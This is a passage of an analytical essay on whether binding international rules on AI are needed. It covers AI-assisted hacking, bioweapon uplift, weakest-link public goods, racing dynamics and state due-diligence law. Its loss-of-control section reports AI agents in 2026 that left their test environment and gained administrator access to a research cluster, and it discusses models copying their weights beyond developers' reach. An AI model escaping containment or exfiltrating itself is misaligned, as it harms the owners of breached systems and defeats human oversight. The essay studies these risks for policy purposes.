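A similar uncertainty surrounds ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI to automate stages of an intrusion. The FBI warned on 13 November that some intruders using it had gained privileged access to networks in less than three hours. By then, researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed on the internet. The New York Times later reported that American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using ARTEX against systems connected to the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*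 notes that the FBI's alert did not publicly make that connection, and China denies any involvement. Firmer evidence that ARTEX is used across borders comes from Microsoft, which separately reported that a China-aligned group used it while targeting hundreds of organisations worldwide.

None of these attacks is known to have caused a disaster, but malware has caused large cross-border damage before. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and caused about 10 billion dollars in damage, by a White House estimate, without modern AI. AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, since one person can run many prolonged attacks at once. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, recent models were increasingly able to sustain long cyber operations with many steps. It is still unknown whether AI will make attacks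 on the scale of NotPetya more common, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws.

A government can require companies that offer models online to refuse suspicious customers, but this does little to control open-weight models. Blocking foreign models could even harm a country's defences. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer.

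### Biological and chemical weapons

A model could help someone make a weapon by explaining methods or correcting mistakes in laboratory work. The advice crosses borders as text, or the model itself does as a file of weights, so customs officers never see either. They have a better chance of stopping equipment and materials, but many of these also have ordinary uses in research and industry.

Chemical and biological weapons differ greatly in how far their effects spread. A chemical agent does most of its damage near the place of release, so it endangers other countries mainly if someone uses it there. A contagious pathogen spreads with travellers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, border closures delayed the virus, but only a few places, mostly islands, kept it out for long. A government could therefore supervise its own laboratories and AI companies perfectly and still face an epidemic that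 began elsewhere. Of the four channels, this one most obviously harms people whose governments did nothing wrong.

How much models help is much less clear. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of those with language models and 6.6 per cent of those without, or about four people and five people if the groups were nearly equal in size. The trial found no sign that models helped novices through the whole process, but with so few successes it could not rule out a moderate benefit.

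The participants also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The result is weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and may need help with different problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of some 30 countries, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

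The idea that AI could enable someone to start a pandemic they couldn't start without it therefore remains conjecture. The risk can still count in favor of binding rules, since a pandemic could kill millions, but the trial is a reason to think amateurs using mid-2025 models are less likely to start one than many warnings imply.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, experts disagree widely about how likely this is. In the report's assessment, systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

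The Hugging Face incident strengthened the concern. The agents had left their test environment, divided work among themselves and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching "a level of capability that could allow for real loss of control". One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggested that it might be the last such warning.

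But people did regain control. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the main model's weights. The agents were mostly trying to pass their tests, sometimes obstructed one another, and in some cases refused to take part. Anthropic saw no evidence in its own three incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it reported that none had copied itself elsewhere. These are largely the companies' own accounts. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts from the OpenAI incident, with almost all the data coming from 7–13 July. Greenblatt explains that their inquiry covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the security breach.

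A loss of control would probably become lasting and international only if an AI system copied its weights to computers its developer could not reach and kept them running there. Each government could shut down the machines on its own territory, but if even one failed to do so, the remaining copies could spread again. A country could try to keep them out by cutting itself off from the internet, but this would come at enormous cost and would not remove copies already inside.

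This scenario is conjecture, and some of the steps look difficult. The owner of a data centre large enough for thousands of copies would probably notice them, but a few copies on rented servers would be much harder to find. How seriously to take it depends mainly on whether systems will come to pursue lasting goals against their developers' wishes, which the 2026 incidents don't settle. Those incidents do show that agents can cause unauthorised harm abroad without such goals.

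### Leading companies and outlying states

The known breaches by AI agents acting on their own came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None is known to have come from a regulatory haven or a state too weak to supervise its laboratories. A treaty imposing strict rules on every country except the United States and China would have prevented none of them. American rules on internal testing, or more care by the companies, might have prevented several.

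The record of incidents is biased because it depends heavily on disclosure. Most victims noticed nothing until a company told them. A laboratory in a permissive country might never examine its records, and would have little reason to publish what it found. The lack of reported incidents from such countries is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. Incidents may also become more likely, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

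For now, the incidents support controlling frontier development wherever it takes place, starting with the countries that host the leading companies. That control may not require an international agreement, since the United States could have regulated these companies alone. But Australia could not have required OpenAI to test its agents more safely in June, and it has no assurance that the United States will do so next time.

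## Can one uncontrolled jurisdiction undo the caution of the rest?

Step 3 of the argument for binding rules implies that if every government except one strictly controlled its AI developers, people in the careful countries would still not be safe, because dangerous work could continue in the remaining one. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reasoned the same way about terrorism and disease in 2004, when he said that "our defenses are only as strong as their weakest link". Stewart Patrick, an American scholar of foreign policy, quotes the remark in his book *Weak Links* (2011), whose introduction appears as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Excerpt*.

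A security vacuum is a place where no authority suppresses a danger, so the danger can grow there and spread. One vacuum leaves the world with some danger, but the claim that it cancels everyone else's caution is much stronger. Several theories from economics and philosophy seem to support this stronger claim.

### Weakest-link goods

A public good benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing to it. For most public goods, the contributions add up. If one country burns less coal, for example, the air improves a little for everyone. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described goods that depend on the smallest contribution instead. His 1985 correction to that article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, gives the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is what everyone gets. His main example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link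 Public Goods*, was a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so anyone who builds higher than that wastes the extra effort.

Eradicating a disease works in much the same way, because a virus that survives in one country can return to the others. According to a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to matter for climate change, but either could keep polio alive. Barrett's *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) found that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox, so success depended on help from the rest. Money was hard to raise even though the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Yet in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett counts smallpox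 among the relatively easy cases. He argues that because no world government can compel states to supply global public goods, an arrangement has to give each state its own reasons to comply.

In one respect weakest-link goods favour cooperation. Brooks reproduces a simple game in which two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both do:

| | The other contributes | The other does not |
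|---|---|---|
| You contribute | You gain 1 | You lose 1 |
| You do not | You gain 0 | You gain 0 |

Under a weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution determines the outcome for everyone, nobody gains by leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least under this rule and most when only the largest contribution counts.

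The players need confidence in each other, which is harder to sustain as their number grows. Suppose that ten states play and all of them must contribute. A state then gains on average from contributing only if the chance that all nine others will contribute is, by its own estimate, above one half. If it thinks each of them is 95 per cent likely to contribute, the chance that all nine will is 63 per cent (0.95 to the ninth power), so it contributes. If it thinks each is 90 per cent likely, the chance falls to 39 per cent, and it doesn't contribute. A treaty could help just by giving states better grounds for trust. But reassurance won't bring in a haven that profits from lax rules, or a government that doesn't believe in the danger, because neither values the benefit as the others do.

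Brooks thinks the island is a bad example, because a landowner can also build a dyke along the border with a careless neighbour. If two owners split a square island in half, each has two side-lengths of coast, and their shared border is one side-length long. One owner can enclose his land with three lengths of dyke and stay dry whatever the other does. If the second owner then protects his own coast, they have built five lengths between them, whereas a single dyke around the island takes four. Cooperation saves a fifth of the cost, but the careful owner doesn't need it to stay dry.

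Countries can protect themselves against some AI harms. For instance, they can harden their networks so that fewer attacks succeed, wherever they start. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, mention computer viruses as an example of a "weaker-link" problem, a milder version of the weakest-link problem in which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. A contagious disease is much harder to keep out, as border closures during the Covid-19 pandemic showed.

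### One optimist among many

Even a well-meaning jurisdiction can undo the caution of the rest. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider actors who all want the best for everyone but disagree about what that is. They imagine that any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and releases them, lowering the temperature for all twenty.

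Suppose an action has a true value V that is negative, so nobody should take it. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and has a probability p of wrongly concluding that V is positive. The probability that at least one actor makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, then p is about 16 per cent. With four actors, the chance that someone goes ahead is about one half. With twenty, as in the aerosol example, it is about 97 per cent.

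The release of an open-weight model fits this pattern closely, because one release is enough and nobody can reverse it. National laws don't remove the problem. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, deferring to them "would merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", since the country most optimistic about an action is the most likely to permit it. An uncontrolled jurisdiction in this sense may have honest officials who have studied the risks and reached a different conclusion.

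Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which actors in such a situation become less willing to act alone, and do not conclude that only binding law can help. The actors could demand a larger margin before acting. In an example with four actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value at 1 or more, instead of anything above zero. They could also hold a majority vote and accept the result. However, both remedies depend on the optimist holding back, and a government that is sure of its own judgement may see no reason to do so.

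The curse also affects treaties. If an agreement takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, any one of them can block it. More signatories make it more likely that one will wrongly reject a good agreement. Drafters who insist on universal membership to close every gap may end up with no agreement.

The main objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might not have been better off if everyone had followed their principle, because dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it helped. They can also point to failures. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported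 a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia and caused a lasting plague. History also contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it is a poor guide to actions that might kill millions.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the most far-reaching version of the security-vacuum argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world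 output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups on their territory from acting illegally. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, especially when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

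Bostrom uses this to make the strongest case against allowing even one lax jurisdiction. He imagines a biological invention so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic that kills billions. In that world, he writes, "it would be unacceptable if even a single state fails" to watch and control its citizens closely enough to prevent such a use. A state that refused out of respect for privacy might otherwise be admirably governed, but its neighbours would see it as similar to a failed state that shelters pirates.

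The conclusion follows if we assume such an invention. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't think every danger requires perfect control. In his example of much more severe global warming, the harm accumulates from many small contributions, and he considers it tolerable if a few polluters escape control. So AI requires control in every state only if its danger resembles that of his pandemic example, where one small group can do irreparable harm. The laboratory trial with novices is some evidence that models of mid-2025 don't pose that kind of danger, but very little evidence that later models don't.

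Even then, Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everyone else would work in place of a treaty.

### Ten jurisdictions and one holdout

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much danger a single holdout adds. Suppose that each of n jurisdictions has an independent chance p of causing a global disaster over some period. The chance that a given jurisdiction does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

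1 − (1 − p)^n

This has the same form as the unilateralist's curse, except that p is the chance of a disaster rather than a misjudgement. If p differs between jurisdictions, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 minus the product of their separate chances of avoiding one. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Ten lax jurisdictions at 5% each | 40% |
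| Nine careful ones at 0.5%, one holdout at 5% | 9% |
| Ten careful ones at 0.5% each | 5% |
| Nine careful ones at 0.5%, with work moving to the holdout and raising its risk to 30% | 33% |

If no AI development moves to the uncontrolled jurisdiction, the nine careful ones achieve almost 90 per cent of the risk reduction that all ten could have achieved. When the individual risks are small, the total is close to their sum, so each jurisdiction's caution reduces it whatever the others do. The risk is therefore more like greenhouse gas emissions, where any country's cuts help, than flooding on the island of Anarchia, where the lowest dyke limits everyone's protection. The holdout still deserves attention because it accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

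In the last case, the holdout's risk would reach 30 per cent if about three quarters of the danger that the other nine removed reappeared there. If all of it reappeared, the holdout's risk would be about 37 per cent and the total would be back at 40 per cent. If the same work were also more dangerous in the holdout, because its laboratories were careless or inexperienced, the nine would have made the world less safe by tightening their rules.

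The holdout can also raise the total without attracting any work, if other governments drop their rules for fear of falling behind it. If four of the nine did so, the total would rise from 9 to about 25 per cent. If all nine did, it would return to 40 per cent.

The example also gives every jurisdiction the same risk at the start. Suppose instead that one leading power has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster and nine smaller countries have a 1 per cent chance each. The combined risk is 36 per cent, and it falls only to 31 per cent if the nine cut their risks tenfold. Their caution makes little difference because they never controlled much of the risk, not because the holdout undid their work. This case is more realistic for 2026, when the known breaches by AI agents acting on their own came from three American developers.

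The risks are independent if a disaster in one jurisdiction does not change the probability of a disaster in another, but they may not be. For example, developers in different countries could all use the same training method, and a hidden flaw in it could affect them all. In the extreme case, a single fact about the technology determines where disasters happen, so whenever a careful jurisdiction suffers one, the lax ones do too. The total risk then equals the highest individual risk. Ten lax jurisdictions would have a total risk of 5 per cent instead of 40, but it would still be 5 per cent if nine of them became careful. The more the risks share a cause, the more the world resembles Hirshleifer's island.

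Careful countries can use their own AI systems to find software flaws or detect outbreaks early, which makes a disaster less likely wherever the dangerous work takes place.

### Fear of a rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how fear erodes caution when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The level of enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

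In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the probability of disaster in equilibrium is 1 − μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams, 67 per cent with three and 80 per cent with five. Halving enmity eliminates the risk with two teams but still leaves it at 60 per cent with five.

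Knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, or if both teams learn each other's as well. An agreement under which laboratories disclosed their progress but accepted no limits could therefore speed up a race, although Armstrong and colleagues also expect that sharing discoveries can build trust and so reduce enmity.

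This model suggests which holdouts are worth fearing. It does not describe a lone holdout among states that follow rules, because all its teams choose their safety freely and dislike each other equally. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8 and 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1. The leader therefore has strong reason to hurry when a rival is nearly its equal, but almost none when the rival is a small haven far behind the frontier. Among states, the near-equal rivals are chiefly the United States and China.

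The feared rival may not be close to building the technology. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, but at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, which set off the British atomic programme. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, he later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Other scientists had justified their work in the same way but continued after Germany's defeat. Reliable knowledge of what a rival wasn't doing might have changed some of these decisions. The model's pessimistic result about information leaves out this possibility.

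### Whether developers would move

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a jurisdiction for its weaker rules. *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), a United Nations University article by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, compares it to the way merchants avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to laxer countries, but he names no company that has done so.

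Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse the same problem as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, the government tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, and companies may finally leave the market. Among many countries, the game can end in any of four ways:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some evasion.
- They harmonise their rules, through treaties or by recognising each other's standards.
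- One large market sets the standard for all, because companies prefer to make a single product. When the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them worldwide.
- Each country insists on a regime of its own, and companies must build separate products or abandon some markets.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Governments that tolerate regulatory differences let companies exploit them, but closing markets to prevent this means losing the benefits of scale. Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries act separately on matters such as computing infrastructure and training data and cooperate where it benefits them. They think universal harmonisation is unlikely in the short to medium term.

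Their example of arbitrage is the United States, where they suggest that a January 2025 executive order withdrawing earlier safety and transparency requirements may have encouraged companies to shift operations there. This is a prediction, not a record of companies that moved. Still, the most attractive lax jurisdiction may be the one that already has the chips and the engineers.

Whether a developer gains by moving depends on what the rule covers. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever they were trained, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its laboratory. Companies that dislike such a rule can keep their products out of the market, as Meta and Apple did when they delayed AI releases in Europe. A rule about training is easier to escape by moving, because it usually applies only to training done in the regulating state or by companies under its law.

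Chinese companies' rental of chips in Malaysia is the best evidence that developers cross borders to avoid a restriction. But they were avoiding an American export ban, not a safety rule, and had no comparable alternative in China. A company that faces only an extra round of testing has a much weaker motive to go abroad.

Environmental economists have studied this question for longer. According to the pollution-haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with lax ones. Early studies mostly found little effect, partly because compliance is a small share of costs in most industries. Later studies accounted for the fact that places with a lot of dirty industry often adopt stricter rules, which can hide the effect, and tended to find that stricter rules do shift some production abroad, especially in industries that can move easily. But wages, capital and closeness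 to customers usually matter more to where companies produce.

AI training resembles those mobile industries in that a company can easily move the finished weights. But few countries offer the chips, power and security that a large training run needs, and moving saves little on compute. Modest rules, such as a test before release, would probably cost too little to justify a move. Under a ban or a long pause, however, a company could not legally do the forbidden work at home at any price. The pressure to relocate is therefore strongest under the most demanding rules, so a treaty that contains them most needs wide membership or control over chips.

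### Weak states as a source of threats

The security-vacuum argument often brings to mind a lawless country. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States from Afghanistan in 2001, American and European governments came to see weak and failing states as a leading source of terrorism, crime and disease. Patrick objects in *Weak Links* that these governments relied on anecdotes. He ranks 141 developing countries by how well they perform the basic functions of a state, then examines their connection to terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, crime, energy insecurity and infectious disease.

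Patrick finds the connection between weak states and terrorism "more complicated and tenuous than often assumed". Most weak states have no serious problem with international terrorists, who are likely to prefer weak but functioning states, such as Pakistan or Kenya, to a collapsed one like Somalia, because they need telephones, transport and banks. In *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*, Patrick (2017) reaches a similar view of organised crime and epidemics. He argues that war-torn countries are not the main drivers, and worries more about states that function reasonably well but have endemic corruption. He also distinguishes between governments that cannot stop a threat and those that don't want to.

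His findings weaken the claim that bad government generally breeds global danger, but they don't refute the claim that one governance vacuum can be enough. Afghanistan was a single country and an exception to the pattern he found. In an earlier paper, *Weak States and Global Threats* (2006), Patrick accepts that weak states often incubate threats.

A developer who wanted to train a frontier model beyond anyone's control would have even more reason than a terrorist to avoid a collapsed state, because the chips would not be safe there. Someone who only wants to misuse an open-weight model, however, could work from a failed state with a generator and a satellite link, or from a rented flat in a well-governed city.

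## Does international law already limit what a state may allow on its territory?

A government that knowingly leaves a dangerous laboratory unsupervised may be breaking international law even if it has signed no treaty on AI. States already owe one another some care over what happens on their territory. Courts developed this duty in disputes over fumes, naval mines and river pollution, and states disagree about whether it extends to software. If the duty were clear and enforceable, step 5 of the argument for binding rules would be much weaker, because governments could apply the law they already have.

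### The Lotus and the freedom of states

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight people died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

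In the 1927 Lotus case, the judges split six to six, and the Court's president, Max Huber, cast the deciding vote for Turkey. The majority held that Turkey's prosecution was lawful because no rule forbade it, and wrote that "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". On this reasoning, a state may host any AI laboratory unless someone can point to a rule against it.

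International law may already limit what a state can allow on its territory. In 1928 Max Huber, sole arbitrator in a dispute over the island of Palmas, wrote that territorial sovereignty brings with it an obligation to protect other states' rights within the territory. States can also create new rules. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas. States later reversed that result by treaty, so that only the ship's flag state or the accused's own country may prosecute an officer after such a collision.

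### Fumes, mines and a pulp mill

The best-known limit comes from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, whose fumes damaged farmland and forests in Washington State. In a 1935 convention, reproduced in Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case* (1952), Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and both governments asked a tribunal to decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed portal on environmental agreements. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

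Lawyers trace the no-harm principle to the Trail Smelter award, but it is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already assumed responsibility for the damage in its convention with the United States, so the arbitrators were not dealing with a government that denied responsibility for a private company. The convention also authorized them to decide what measures the smelter should adopt, which is why they could limit its sulphur emissions according to season and weather and require instruments to record them.

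The Corfu Channel case is closer to AI because it did not involve pollution. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait closely, must have known of the minefield and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Britain had also violated Albanian sovereignty when its navy, to secure the mines as evidence, swept the channel without Albania's consent.

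Pulp Mills (2010) concerned what a state must do before any harm occurs. Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river it shares with Argentina, and a Finnish company built one. The Court found that Uruguay had broken a 1975 treaty by not notifying the two countries' river commission in time. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. But the Court had refused to suspend construction in 2006, and Argentina failed to prove unlawful pollution. The 2010 judgment let the mill keep running and treated the finding of a procedural breach as a sufficient remedy.

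In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under these articles, the host state should authorise such activities in advance, assess their risks, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected. A United Nations background note mentions earlier models, including the 1992 Rio Declaration and two conventions that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The articles never became a treaty, but lawyers often cite them as evidence of customary international law.

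The International Court of Justice applied the duty of prevention to greenhouse gases in its climate opinion of July 2025. According to the University of Auckland, the court required "stringent" due diligence and held that the duty can cover an activity too small to matter alone, because the danger comes from total emissions over time. Similar reasoning could apply to AI if many laboratories each added a little risk. But the opinion is advisory, so it is not binding, and it concerns the environment.

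### What due diligence requires

The customary no-harm rule requires states to exercise due diligence, not to achieve a particular result, as Columbia Law School explains in its discussion of the climate opinion. A government that took reasonable care has not broken the rule even if harm occurs. Applying this standard means asking what the government could foresee, what it could do, and whether it did enough given the danger.

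*'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) distinguishes two customary duties that treat foreseeability differently. Under the Corfu Channel principle, a state is responsible only if it knew or should have known of acts on its territory contrary to another state's rights. Under the no-harm principle, a risk of significant harm is enough, and the International Law Commission expects governments to keep up with scientific developments that reveal such risks. "Significant" means more than detectable, but not necessarily serious. Since the disclosures of 2026, a government that hosts a frontier laboratory could hardly claim not to know that AI agents may break into foreign computers.

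Coco and Dias go further, arguing that because AI is well known to fail in situations it was not trained for, a state can be presumed to know of any harm from using it in such situations. Taken literally, this would make almost every AI failure foreseeable. A court would more likely ask whether the government had reason to expect this kind of harm from this developer.

A state has a duty to control harmful activity on its territory, and courts judge whether it has done so according to its capacity, though every state must acquire a minimum of working government. The duty is therefore lighter for a state too weak to regulate and heaviest for the leading AI powers. A state that could supervise its developers but chooses not to because it wants their business cannot use lack of capacity as an excuse.

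Coco and Dias suggest that reasonable measures for AI may include impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. In Pulp Mills, the Court required states to enforce their rules vigilantly as well as adopt them. Judges may also consult international standards, so soft law can make the duty more specific. Even so, McIntyre points out in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that governments may struggle to know what the duty requires in practice.

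The greater the danger, the more care a state must take. The Commission's definition of risk includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. A 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people abroad has the same expected toll as the certain death of 100, so a government cannot ignore an activity merely because disaster is unlikely. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted a similar definition, but only for the environment beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

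*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It combines the duty to protect life under human rights law with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. It cites a 2011 opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which linked precaution to due diligence and required action where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

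Both parts of the argument are disputed. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some authorities apply the precautionary principle only to the environment, and that its meaning remains unclear. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, and in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend that jurisdiction to people abroad affected by a state's emissions. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a broader view in 2017. The precautionary principle also does not specify which measures a state must take, so a government could accept the whole argument and still regulate lightly.

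### A claim over damaged hospitals

Suppose country A knows that a frontier developer on its territory runs powerful agents without supervision, and does nothing about it. The agents break into hospital networks in country B, equipment fails, and patients die. B brings a claim against A.

B would struggle to claim that A itself attacked the hospitals because, as Just Security notes, the acts of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state. But B can base its claim on A's failure to act, much as Britain did over mines that nobody could trace. B would have to show that A knew or should have known of the danger, could have intervened, failed to take reasonable steps, and thereby contributed to the damage. The damage must also be significant. Deaths in hospitals clearly meet that test, but the breach of Australia's Medicare portal might not.

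A would probably reply that the duty doesn't cover software. The Institut de Droit International (2023) quotes a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice described it as a duty to respect "the environment of other States". The Commission's articles also cover only activities whose physical consequences cause harm across a border. Coco and Dias answer that the principle is older than environmental law, and that state practice recognises some non-physical harm, such as anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples are weak support because both arise from a physical hazard. The deaths themselves are a better argument for B, though it would still have to persuade a court that computer commands can count as a physical cause.

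Governments disagree on the same question for cyber operations. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation, and Costa Rica officially extends the duty to non-physical harm caused through computer networks. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not convinced that customary law contains such a rule for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states "should not" knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber acts.

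The disagreement is over whether an old duty applies automatically to a new technology or needs new support from state practice. Coco and Dias argue that it applies automatically. The Corfu Channel judgment supports them, since the Court did not ask whether states had a special custom about mines. But a court would hesitate to impose the duty on a state that had openly rejected it for cyberspace. *Just Security* rightly says only that international law "arguably" requires care over AI agents.

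Even if the duty applies, B needs evidence. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. If B does identify the developer, the most useful records are in A, and B cannot lawfully send agents there to seize them. The Corfu Channel judgment helps to some extent, because it allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the facts lay within Albania's exclusive control.

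To win compensation, B must also show that A's inaction caused the deaths. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded Bosnia no compensation for that breach because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the genocide. A could similarly argue that the agents would have passed any test it might have ordered.

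B may also have no court that can hear its claim. In each of the cases above, the defendant had consented to the proceedings, through a treaty, a special agreement or, in Albania's case, a letter. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, and China has no such acceptance in force. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion without either country's consent, as it did on climate change. That opinion could clarify whether the duty covers AI, but it would not require anyone to pay compensation.

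A judgment would probably come long after the damage. The Court awarded Britain about £844,000 in 1949, and Albania agreed to a settlement only in 1992. A court with jurisdiction can order interim measures to prevent irreparable harm, but B would have to know about the danger beforehand, and its request could still fail, as Argentina's request to suspend construction did.

The hospitals could sue the developer instead. But compensation standards vary widely between countries, as Tran notes, and victims find it hard to prove negligence or a defect when a model's workings are opaque. The EU has eased the burden of proof in its revised Product Liability Directive, but it never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. A damages award also has little value if the harm exceeds everything the developer owns.

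A treaty can make states strictly liable, which means a claimant doesn't have to prove fault. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Under a similar rule for AI, B wouldn't have to prove that A had been careless, but would still have to trace the agents to A. Tran considers strict liability and shared compensation funds, but sees substantial political and economic barriers to a binding international scheme.

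### What the general duty leaves open

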